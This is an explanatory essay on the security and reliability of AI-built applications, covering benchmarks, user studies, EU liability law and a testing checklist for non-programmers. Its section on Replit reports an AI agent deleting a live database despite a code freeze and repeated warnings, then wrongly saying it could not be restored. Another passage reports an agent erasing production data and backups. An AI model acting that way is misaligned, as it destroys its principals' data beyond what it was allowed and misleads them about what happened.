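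Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, has extended the benchmark to 200 tasks and tests newer models on it. The table combines the original benchmark's results with those from Endor Labs, which are published in *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026).

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working solutions with a flaw |
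|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

In Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced working solutions at the same rate, but GPT-5.5's solutions were secure more than twice as often. Someone who checked only whether the features worked would have thought the two models equally good.

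Security has improved considerably since 2025, but more than half of the working solutions from the two newest models in the table still had a security flaw. Fable 5.1 produced a larger number of secure solutions than Opus 5 mainly because more of its solutions worked. The share of working solutions with a flaw was almost the same for both models.

The comparison with the 2025 result is approximate. Endor tells agents to follow security best practices, while Zhao and colleagues gave no security guidance, so a user who says nothing about security might get worse results than Endor's. Endor also removes solutions that a model appears to have memorised from its training data, which may include the projects' own repairs. Without that correction, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% on security and Fable 5.1 41.3%. The correction makes sense in the salon owner's case, because the AI can't have memorised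 repairs to an application that didn't exist before.

Every task is one that human programmers first implemented insecurely, so these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary feature is insecure. The original programmers would score 100% for function and zero for security. Scoring above zero doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is a safer programmer than they were, just as a student who gets 37% on the questions a classmate missed isn't necessarily the better student.

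One of the tasks came from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Its programmers had served the error log without requiring a login, so anyone on the same network could read it. Fable 5.1 read the relevant code, found that files served this way bypassed the login check, and wrote a version that required a login. No other combination on Endor's list had solved the task securely.

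When Zhao and colleagues told an agent which kinds of security flaw to avoid, security improved, but the share of working solutions fell by about seven percentage points. A maker who can see the failures but not the improved security might conclude that the warning had made the AI worse.

BaxBench, another benchmark from 2025, is closer to what an app-building platform does because it has models write the server side of web applications from scratch. It then runs expert-designed attacks on the results. At publication, even the best model produced working programs for only about 60% of the tasks, and the attacks succeeded on about half of the working programs. Those scores are old, and later models are much better at building applications that work.

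Veracode, which sells software security testing, reports much less progress. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models produced secure code for 56% of tasks on average, which the company says has not changed. This average covers more than 100 models tested over four years, so a few good new ones would hardly change it, and the top score is more informative. GPT-5.5 led the summer 2026 tests with 68%, but *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (Watson, 2025) had reported 72% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini in November 2025.

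Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that more than 95% of AI-written code has correct syntax, while about 55% is secure. Correct syntax means only that the code follows the grammar of its programming language. Code with correct syntax can still do the wrong thing, such as calculate the wrong price, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how often working code is insecure.

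Some differences in security may come from the ready-made software an application uses rather than from the AI. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two coding agents to build the same web application without specifying any security settings, then ran 33 attack tests on the results. They concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework, the toolkit on which each version was built. The study covered only 12 sessions, but its conclusion fits the Lovable and Moltbook cases, in which safety depended on whether somebody had set up row-level security. A platform with safe defaults can protect makers who don't know which security settings to ask for.

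### What programmers believed about their own code

Benchmarks measure only the code. A 2022 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford, "Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?", also measured what people thought of the code. The researchers gave 47 people, many of them students, short programming tasks that involved security, such as encrypting a message or adding a record to a database. Of these, 33 could use an AI assistant based on an early OpenAI coding model, and the other 14 worked without one.

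Overall, the people with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. On the database task, 36% of them wrote code that was open to an injection attack, compared with 7% of those without the assistant. That 7% is one person in a group of 14, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Later studies have not consistently found that AI makes people's code less secure. In "Lost at C" (2023), Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C. Those with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. Owura Asare and colleagues reported in 2024 that programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote more secure solutions to a harder problem, but Copilot made no difference on an easier one. The effect evidently depends on the task and the tool.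 These results concern the security of the code, so they don't contradict Perry's finding about what people believed.

All three experiments used assistants far weaker than today's, and the participants could read the code. The salon owner has less evidence to judge by. A better AI might also change her confidence and her application's security by different amounts. Non-developers in Fawzy's survey tended to accept that AI-written code can hide problems. She may accept this too and still believe that her own booking page is safe, especially if nothing has gone wrong with it.

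In Perry's experiment, participants who trusted the AI less and put more work into rephrasing their requests wrote code with fewer security flaws. This seems to conflict with Deng's finding that detailed technical instructions made flaws more likely to return. One possible explanation is that people who rephrased their requests had noticed something wrong with the answers. A detailed request helps if the person writing it knows what a secure solution looks like, but otherwise the AI may carry out a bad idea.

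## How much checking the stakes call for

A security specialist might charge the salon owner $600 to look for flaws that expose her customer list. Whether that is money well spent depends on how likely her application is to contain a harmful defect, how likely the specialist is to find it, and how much she would lose if nobody did. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a harmful defect, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, *L* is the loss she avoids by repairing it in time, and *C* is the money and hours the check takes. The table uses invented figures to show the rule for two applications.

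| | Private recipe application | Clinic's booking system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful defect (*p*) | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that the check finds it (*d*) | 50% | 70% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $20 | $200,000 |
| Average saving (*p* × *d* × *L*) | $3 | $14,000 |
| Cost of the check (*C*) | $30, for an hour's work | $1,500, for a specialist's day |

The recipe application is three times as likely to be defective, but only the clinic's check is worth making.

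The estimates can be rough. Even if the recipe application were certain to have a defect, an hour of checking would save only $10 on average. The clinic's check pays for itself if the chance of a defect is above about 1.1%, and nobody can know that the chance is lower than that just by clicking through the application.

The clinic can also use the rule to decide when to stop checking. If the first specialist finds nothing, the chance of a defect falls from 10% to about 3.2%. A second specialist who independently catches 70% of defects would then save about $4,500 on average. A third would save about $1,400, which is less than the fee. If specialists tend to miss the same defects, the second would save less than $4,500.

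Some checks aren't worth making no matter how much is at stake. Even if the clinic's staff spent a week clicking through the preview, they would be very unlikely to discover an exposed database.

Averages can also make checking look less valuable than it is. If a $200,000 loss would close the clinic, its owners have good reason to spend more on checking than it would save them on average, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

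Sometimes limiting the damage a defect could do takes less work than looking for the defect. Copying the recipes into a document takes two minutes and protects them against any fault that might delete them, including faults nobody has thought of.

### What makes a failure expensive

Several things can make a loss large. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as letting strangers copy a list of patients, sending a message to 900 customers, or deleting the only copy of a file. A fault in a payment page can take money from people who can't spare it, and a fault in a medication schedule can injure patients. Having more users also makes the loss larger, because the same mistake can harm each of them.

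Silent errors can cost more than obvious ones. If the salon's page crashes on a Saturday morning, the owner finds out within the hour and loses perhaps $200 in bookings. If it undercharges three customers a week by $15 each, she loses $2,340 in a year without noticing.

The kind of application is a poor guide to the stakes. A clinic's page that shows only its opening hours needs little checking. A recipe collection with a nut-allergy filter needs much more, because a guest could end up in hospital if the filter fails to exclude a recipe containing marzipan.

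### When other people bear the loss

A maker who counts only her own losses may skip a check that would be worthwhile if she also counted other people's. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the salon's application exposes its customer list, and the $600 specialist would find the flaw 60% of the time. A leak would cost the owner $2,000 in lost business. It would also cost each of her 900 customers $20 in nuisance calls and wasted time, or $18,000 in total.

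The check costs $600 and saves the owner $240 on average, so she would be better off without it. But it saves her and her customers a combined $2,400, four times its cost. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders, such as these customers, an externality. The customers can't easily correct for it because they may not know that nobody examined the page.

The platform may be able to prevent the loss more cheaply than anyone else. A safer default setting that cost $1 million and protected 100,000 applications would work out to $10 per application. But because its liability is capped, the platform also bears only a small part of its customers' losses, so it can miscalculate in the same way.

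### The case for accepting unread code

When the person who makes a program is its only user, accepting the code unread is often sensible. She knows what she wants from the program, bears the loss if it fails, and would spend more time checking the code than she could lose to a failure. If the program breaks, she can ask the AI for another, provided she has a copy of her data.

Nearly everyone already relies on code they haven't read. The salon owner never inspected the software in her phone, and professional programmers routinely install packages written by strangers. But that software has usually had many other users who ran into its faults and reported them, while only the owner has ever used her application.

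Reading code is also an imperfect way to find faults. In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph argues that code review isn't meant to catch bugs, and that people who have to review an AI's code should strengthen their automated checks. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they read. People can also check code without reading it. The salon owner, who can't read hers, can open her bookings page on a phone that has never logged in.

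Needless distrust can also cost her money. She should compare the application with what she would otherwise use, such as a paper diary. A diary can also contain double bookings, and anybody at the counter can read it. If the diary loses three $60 appointments a month and the application loses one, rejecting the application because it isn't perfect costs her $120 a month.

Falling error rates strengthen the argument for checking less, but more for some kinds of fault than for others. AI-built applications now pass far more scripted trials than they did in March 2026, but more than half of the working solutions from the latest models in Endor Labs' tests still had a security flaw. In the clinic example, the check would remain worthwhile until the chance of a defect fell to about a ninth of its present level.

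### From prototype to daily dependence

All these arguments hold only if the stakes stay as they were when the maker accepted the application. Suppose a woman makes the recipe application for herself in January and sensibly doesn't check it. In March her sister asks for the link. In June she adds the nut filter for her nephew, and by October, 40 parents at his school are using it to plan lunches.

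Each change took a few minutes, and she never decided to publish a health application. The check that would have been a waste of time in January is now clearly worth making, but nothing has prompted her to reconsider. Nine months without an obvious failure may have made her more confident, although for most of that time nobody with an allergy was using the application.

Makers in companies sometimes need help from an engineer, who then looks at the software afresh. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Edeokoh describes a case at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, where a colleague in marketing had vibe coded a prototype. When Edeokoh's team had to scale it up, they found faults that made it unsafe to put into production. An app-building platform that hosts prototypes and finished applications in the same way can remove this check, because the maker may never need to ask an engineer for help.

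### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who invests in business software companies, spent nine days vibe coding an application on Replit for SaaStr, the community he runs. SaaStr reports that Replit's AI agent then deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and according to SaaStr he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. The warnings were only text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete everything. SaaStr says Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze.

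The preview and the live application also shared one database, so the agent could destroy real records while working on what looked like a test copy. SaaStr admits it had never considered this. A customer who clicked through the preview would have had no reason to suspect it.

The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the database. LatestLY reproduces his July 18 post reporting that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work". SaaStr calls the agent's claim a lie, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which would explain the mistake without any intent to deceive. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent.

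Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). He announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools, and a mode that lets customers plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, the separate databases began as a trial feature for new applications. With separate databases, Replit no longer relies on the agent to obey a warning. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. It advised businesses to use vibe coding for prototypes and non-critical applications.

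SaaStr called the deletion a catastrophic failure. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, quotes the magazine Fast Company as saying it was not a catastrophic software failure. The lasting loss was small only because the data could be recovered from a usable backup.

Backups only go back so far, too. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can restore a live database to any point in the past 7 days on one paid plan and the past 28 days on two others. That is enough to recover from a sudden deletion. But if a fault had been corrupting the salon's invoices unnoticed for five weeks, Replit could not restore a version from before the fault began.

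A single mistake can also destroy both the data and its backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (lifeof_jer), a company founder describes how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, sent one command to the hosting provider that deleted a live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. A copy stored where the agent had no access would have survived.

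### The dispute over rsync

In the second case, an expert did check his AI's work. Rsync is a free tool for copying files between computers. The Register's *'Please do not vibe f–- up this software'* notes that rsync dates from the 1990s and many backup products and IT departments depend on it. Its maintainer, Andrew Tridgell, is one of its original creators.

Version 3.4.3, released on May 20, 2026, fixed six vulnerabilities but broke some people's incremental backups, which save space by storing only the changes since an earlier backup. The new version blocked file paths that an attacker might use to escape from a permitted folder. On some servers, it also rejected legitimate paths to an earlier backup in a neighbouring folder, according to the release notes reproduced in *CVS commit* (wiz, 2026). Other functions failed too.

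The faults spread well beyond people who follow rsync's development. Ubuntu's *[USN-8349-2] rsync regression* (2026) reports that Ubuntu's own security update introduced the faults into four Ubuntu releases. Users who looked through rsync's recent changes found dozens credited to "tridge and claude", meaning Tridgell and Anthropic's AI, and many blamed the AI.

The critics' best argument is how much of the code changed. According to OSnews, a site that covers operating systems, AI-assisted work added about 16,000 lines and removed 6,000 within weeks, in a program of about 65,000 lines that most people considered finished. An OSnews reader replied that most of the new code seemed to be tests, which can't break a backup by themselves.

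Critics also found at least one specific mistake. A forum user called GodelNumbering pointed to a change, written with Claude, that made rsync clear every new piece of memory before using it. This can hurt performance when the amount of memory is large, though it looks like a harmless precaution. Version 3.4.4 reversed the change, according to the release notes.

Tridgell, who is retired, replied that AI-generated security reports had flooded the project and that he could not keep up with them alone. Linuxiac's *Rsync 3.4.3 Regressions Trigger Debate Over AI-Assisted Code* quotes him denying that he vibe coded the new test suite. He said he had designed it, planned how to validate it, used AI for "the grunt work" and reviewed every part himself. He also said that the uses of rsync that failed were valid but uncommon, and that neither the existing tests nor his manual trials had included them.

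The rsync project gives the same explanation on its website, blaming a test suite that covered too little and the difficulty of testing a security release widely before publication. Sending the new version to thousands of testers would have risked revealing the flaws to attackers while everyone else was still exposed. But users who stayed on the old version to protect their backups kept its six vulnerabilities.

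In *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*, Purslane (2026) compared releases by the number of bugs per ten commits, or recorded code changes. Among the AI-assisted releases, version 3.4.3 had a higher rate than about three-quarters of the 35 earlier releases made without Claude, and version 3.4.2 had a higher rate than about a third. Version 3.4.1, made without AI, had the highest rate. Purslane concluded that the AI-assisted releases were statistically indistinguishable from the others.

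| Version | Commits made with Claude | Bugs | Bugs per 10 commits | Time as the latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4.1 | 0 of 9 | 102 | 113.3 | 15 months |
| 3.4.2 | 9 of 50 | 4 | 0.8 | 22 days |
| 3.4.3 | 28 of 34 | 23 | 6.8 | 19 days |

The last column, which comes from the release dates, weakens the comparison. Purslane assigned most bugs to the latest version at the time somebody reported them, so the 102 bugs assigned to 3.4.1 came in over 15 months. Reports about 3.4.3 arrived more than five times as fast. Publicity probably explains some of the difference, because far more people were looking for faults.

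Two releases are also too few to show that AI made no difference, and the count gives a spelling mistake the same weight as a failed backup. The dispute therefore leaves open whether the AI made rsync less reliable, but it does show that an experienced programmer's review can miss faults that appear only in other people's set-ups.

Tridgell (2026) apologised on June 8 in *rsync 3.4.4 released, regression fixes* and invited trusted outsiders to test future security releases before publication. The next major release, in August, fixed 33 catalogued vulnerabilities (Tridgell, 2026, *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*), a sign of how risky it had been to leave the "finished" program alone. That release had more tests and testers, but Debian, another operating system, still added three patches for new regressions to its version.

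### Patient records on the open internet

*An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story* (Brunner, 2026) describes a much worse judgement of the stakes. Tobias Brunner, a Swiss software developer, heard at a medical appointment that someone at the practice had watched a video about how easy it was to build software with AI. The practice had then used a coding agent to make its own patient management system, imported all its patient data and published the system on the internet.

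According to widal's *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, Brunner could read and change every patient's record after thirty minutes of investigation. The database had no access control. The system also sent recordings of appointments to two AI services for summaries.

The story rests on one patient's account, but researchers have found the same flaw in many other AI-built applications. This case combined almost everything that raises the stakes: health, personal data, many people, and an exposure that nobody at the practice could see in normal use. It was even more dangerous because the records could also be changed, and a doctor might act on an altered allergy or prescription.

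The case for accepting unread code fails here even if the system did everything the staff wanted. The practice could have bought an established product, so the benefit was mainly lower cost or greater convenience. The patients bore most of the risk and had no part in the decision.

People over-trusted medical software long before AI could write it. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. In an investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found that the manufacturer had left out hardware safety locks used in earlier models and relied on software instead. An earlier model had one of the same software faults, but its locks had prevented harm, so its years of safe use were poor evidence that the code was correct.

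### What European law assigns to makers and platforms

One way to correct a maker's calculation is to make her pay for the harm her software does to others. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products that enter the market or commercial use after December 8, 2026, and member states must pass their own laws to put it into effect.

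Many descriptions give the date as December 9, as the original text did. That wording left products from December 9 itself uncovered, because the old rules applied to products from before that date and the new rules only to products from after it. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrects the error.

If the salon were in Dublin, the owner would probably count as the manufacturer of her booking page. The definition includes anyone who develops a product or has one designed, and it applies even if a business offers the product free. An injured customer would have to prove that the page was defective and that the defect had caused them damage, but not that the owner had been careless, so three evenings of testing would be no defence.

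She could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Her inability to read code wouldn't meet that standard if a specialist could have found the defect.

However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, but not to the defective product itself or to property that people use only for work
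- the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work

A patient could claim compensation if a faulty system changed a prescription and injured them, and a person could also claim if an application destroyed their family photographs. Lemkin could not have claimed for his database, because it held business data. The salon's customers could not claim for a $15 overcharge, or for a leak of their phone numbers that caused no medically recognised harm.

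The platform may also be liable if it supplied a faulty component, such as a login system, that made the application defective. It has a defence if the defect came from the application's design or from the maker's instructions. With vibe coding, the maker may write only a few sentences of instructions and leave the rest of the design to the platform's AI. No court has applied the new directive yet, so it is unclear who would be responsible if the AI left out a protection that the maker never mentioned.

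A contract can't limit what an injured person may claim, so Lovable's "as is" clause would not protect it against an injured customer of the salon. But if the owner paid the customer and then tried to recover the money from Lovable, the limits in her own contract might still apply, because the rule covers only the injured person's claim.

The directive mostly exempts private and hobby software. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and the woman with the recipe application hasn't put it on the market. But these exemptions depend on whether the software is commercial, regardless of how dangerous it is, and her nut filter could injure a child as badly as one that a company sells.

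The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead requires manufacturers to build security in from the start. Most of its duties begin on December 11, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours (TechInformed, 2026). This gives the salon owner little help in discovering a leak, because the deadline starts only when the manufacturer knows about the exploitation.

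The act may not cover her page anyway. Under guidance the European Commission published in July, as summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the act covers applications that customers download and install on their phones, but not software that runs elsewhere and that people only access. Thomas Murray (2026) points out that the guidance isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can rule definitively.

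The act therefore generally leaves out a booking page that opens in a browser, but could cover a downloadable version with the same flaw. Open-source software is generally exempt unless it is part of a commercial activity. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* (2026), commercial activity can include making money from services offered through the software, as well as selling it.

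For leaked phone numbers, the EU's data protection law matters more than either of these, and the liability directive doesn't change it. Under that law, a business that decides why and how to use its customers' personal data must take appropriate steps to keep that data secure, even if an AI wrote the software.

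## A practical check before acceptance and what helps people apply it

A maker who can't read code can still find many serious faults before anyone else uses the application. The first six of the seven steps below require a browser, a phone, a calculator and perhaps a day, while the seventh requires a specialist.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what must never happen | Rules the maker never gave the AI | Dangers nobody thought of |
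| 2. List the data and who may see it | Information the application doesn't need or shows to the wrong people | Copies in logs or outside services |
| 3. Enter wrong, empty and extreme values | Missing checks, double charges, false success messages | Requests that bypass the form, problems with many users at once |
| 4. Log in with two accounts | Pages that show one user's data to another | Data that only a specially written request can reach |
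| 5. Compare results with cases worked by hand | Wrong sums, misread rules | Cases nobody worked out, rules the maker has misunderstood |
| 6. Restore a backup | Missing or incomplete backups | Damage older than the oldest backup |
| 7. Get an independent audit if the stakes are high | Security flaws that ordinary use doesn't reveal | Some flaws even so, and anything that changes later |

The maker should test a separate copy filled with invented people, so that a failed test harms nobody.

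### Checking a swimming club's site

Suppose the volunteer treasurer of a swimming club has vibe coded a site where its 240 members, 90 of them children, can join, pay their fees and update their details. He has clicked through it and everything seems to work.

He begins by listing what must never happen. One family must never see another's details. The site must never charge anyone twice or record a payment that hasn't arrived. Only he may change fees or issue refunds. When he shows the list to the club secretary, she adds that a separated parent must not see the other parent's new phone number. The site already breaks her rule because he had asked the AI for one shared login per family, so he asks for separate logins.

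He should keep the list, because an AI can break an old rule while adding something new. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems, including Lovable, build the same four applications through a series of requests. One application was a schedule that limited each speaker to one slot. When a later request allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems stopped enforcing that limit, though nobody had asked them to remove it.

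Next he lists the data and who may see it:

| | The member or the parent who entered it | Coaches | Treasurer | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emergency contacts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Medical notes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fees and payments | Yes | No | Yes | No |

While making the table, he notices that the coaches' page shows which families owe money, and has the AI remove that information. The joining form also asks for home addresses, which the club never uses. He deletes that question too, so that the site doesn't hold addresses someone could steal.

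Then he tests invalid entries by leaving the name blank, putting letters in the phone number and giving a birth date in 2062. The site rejects the first two but accepts the birth date and offers a junior membership. With the payment service in test mode, so that no money moves, he presses "Pay" twice quickly and gets two charges. He changes an emergency contact and sees "Saved", but when he reloads the page the old number is back.

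Reloading the application is worth the few seconds it takes. Vir and colleagues found 23 failures in the applications they studied, and several appeared only after a reload. The speakers disappeared from Lovable's version of the schedule. The image galleries from all three systems saved favourites by position instead of by image, so different pictures were marked as favourites after the reload.

For the two-account test, the treasurer invents two families and logs in as the Parks on his laptop and the Lunds on his phone. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References*, a guide from a web security nonprofit, recommends at least two users who each have their own data, plus accounts with different privileges, such as a member and an administrator. Neither family's screens show the other's details, and the site blocks members from the treasurer's page. But the web address of the Parks'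 receipt ends in 118, and when he types that address into the phone, the receipt opens for the Lunds.

The AI corrects this, and the test passes. But a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from American and Australian security agencies, warns of attackers who put another user's identifier in the requests they send to a site. The treasurer can try this only where the identifier appears in his browser's address bar.

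Next, he tests the fees. Adults pay $240 per calendar year and children pay $120. Families of three or more get 10% off, and people who join during the year pay for the remaining months, including the month they join. He works out the answers before looking at the site's, because it is easy to convince yourself that a plausible number is right.

| Case | By hand | On the site |
|---|---|---|
| One adult, full year | $240 | $240 |
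| Two adults and a child, full year | $540 | $540 |
| One adult, joining October 1 | $60 | $40 |
| Two adults and a child, joining July 1 | $270 | $225 |

The site leaves out the month somebody joins. He would have missed this if he had tried only full-year memberships. He also tries to work out the fee for a swimmer who turns 18 in May and finds the club has no rule for it. The committee decides to go by age on January 1.

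One item in *Making Antigravity Think Like a Hacker*, a checklist a user posted on a Google developer forum, is whether a maker could recover from a wiped database. To find out, the treasurer deletes the Parks from the test copy and restores the previous day's version. The Parks come back, but that morning's two test payments are gone, and so are the children's swimming certificates, which the platform stores separately. He can re-enter payments from the payment service's records, and he starts keeping a weekly copy of everything else on an encrypted drive at home, where the AI can't delete it.

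An audit is worth paying for if the average loss it prevents is greater than the fee, but a beginner may find that hard to estimate. A simpler rule is to get an audit before an application takes payments, before it holds children's data or other people's health, identity or bank details, and whenever a fault could injure someone. The club's site meets several of these conditions. A specialist quotes $1,500. If there is a 15% chance of a serious leak, a 60% chance that the specialist finds the flaw, and a loss of $30,000 to the club and its members together, the audit prevents an average loss of $2,700, which is more than the fee.

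The specialist sends requests straight to the database and finds that any logged-in member can download every emergency contact. The AI had fixed the same flaw for the receipts but not for the contacts. After the AI adds the missing rule, the specialist repeats the request and gets nothing.

The treasurer can now accept the site, restrict it or reject it. He should reject it if it still breaks one of his rules and he can't get that fixed. If he doubts a part he can do without, he can leave it out. He decides to restrict the site. The medical notes stay on paper at the pool, where the coaches need them. Members pay on the payment service's own page, so the club's site never handles a card number. During the first renewal season, he compares the site's total with the payment service's every week. Whenever he changes the site, he repeats the tests that the change could affect, and he gets another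 audit if he changes who may see what. If the repair had not stopped members from downloading the contacts, he would have bought an established membership system instead.

Case studies suggest that non-programmers can do much of this. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a professor of primary school studies wrote a specification, had Google's AI Studio build the application, tested it and got its bugs fixed, all in Romanian. She was already skilled with AI tools and co-wrote the paper, so other people might find it harder. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) presents a systematic testing method and claims to prove that non-developers can use it to get a "bug-free" application. Its one example, a database application, can't prove that. The treasurer's site passed all his own tests, but the specialist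 still found the exposed contacts.

### Using an application that someone else made

A parent who receives a link to the club's site can ask three questions, since she can't restore its backups or commission an audit. She shouldn't try to open other families' records, because doing so may be illegal even if the site allows it.

**Who runs it?** She should look for a named person or organisation and a way to reach them. If she already knows the treasurer, she can ask him whether anyone has checked the site. WeLiveSecurity's *Is that new (vibe coded) app safe?* (2026), an advice article from the security company ESET, also suggests checking how long the developer has been around and reading the negative reviews for mentions of privacy. It says vibe-coded applications aren't necessarily dangerous, but warns that being listed in an app store doesn't make an application safe. Popular applications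 can also be unsafe. The article describes one on Lovable with more than 100,000 views in which a researcher found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them reportedly critical.

One check is whether the software asks for more information than it needs. A swimming club, for example, needs an emergency contact but not a passport number. Someone signing up can leave optional questions blank, use a unique password, and pay through a payment service they recognise.

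**How can she leave?** Before she enters much data, she should find out whether she can download it, delete her account and stop any recurring payment. She should also keep a copy of anything important outside the application.

None of this would tell her whether strangers can read the club's database. It reduces what she could lose if they can.

### Warnings and prompts to think first

Makers also have to be willing to check, and designers of AI systems have tried various ways to make people more careful. Most of the experiments tested AI answers rather than applications, but they show which kinds of help improve people's judgement and which only make them more suspicious.

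In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two hard questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered by themselves, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the law school questions wrong about half the time. One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, or with the answer implied but not stated.

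The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the law school questions when it differed from their own.

| Aid | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% |

All three aids led people to follow less bad advice, but with two of them people also seemed to follow less good advice. If 90 of every 100 pieces of advice were good, then at these rates highlighting would lead people to follow about 2 fewer bad pieces and about 13 fewer good ones. The drop in good advice followed could be due to chance in an experiment of this size, but a designer who counted only the bad advice would miss it.

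The reminder did best on the law school questions, which is surprising because its wording never changed. It had no clear benefit on the jars, and Bo and colleagues made enough comparisons that one success could be luck. They also suspect that people would learn to ignore it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That conclusion fits the jar results better than the law school results.

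On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than when they made the right choice. Among the individual groups, this was clear only for people who saw the highlighting, which designers had meant as a warning. The reminder had a better effect, since people who saw it but still followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice.

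Everyone in this experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which itself prompts people to think and may be why the aids added so little. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such prompts in "To Trust or to Think" (2021). People had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who were just given a suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A platform that lets customers choose between designs may therefore end up with a less effective one.

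The wording of a warning also matters, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. When the AI began its answers with "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

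*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends slowing people down at critical moments, for example with an extra click. For a maker, the critical moment is publishing. But an extra click requires no new information, and people soon learn to make it without thinking. If the platform instead asked the treasurer what an adult who joins on October 1 should pay, before showing him the site's answer of $40, he would have to work out the fee himself.

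### Original sources, AI explanations and verification counts

Other aids give people something to check against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (March 2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI's explanation.

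| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Correct answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two rows marked "about" are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They show why overall accuracy can mislead. The three groups had nearly the same overall accuracy, but people with AI explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. Their overall accuracy stayed close to that of the other groups because they also accepted almost every correct answer. If fewer answers had been wrong, their overall accuracy would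 have been even higher, although they would have been no better at spotting errors. They were also as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

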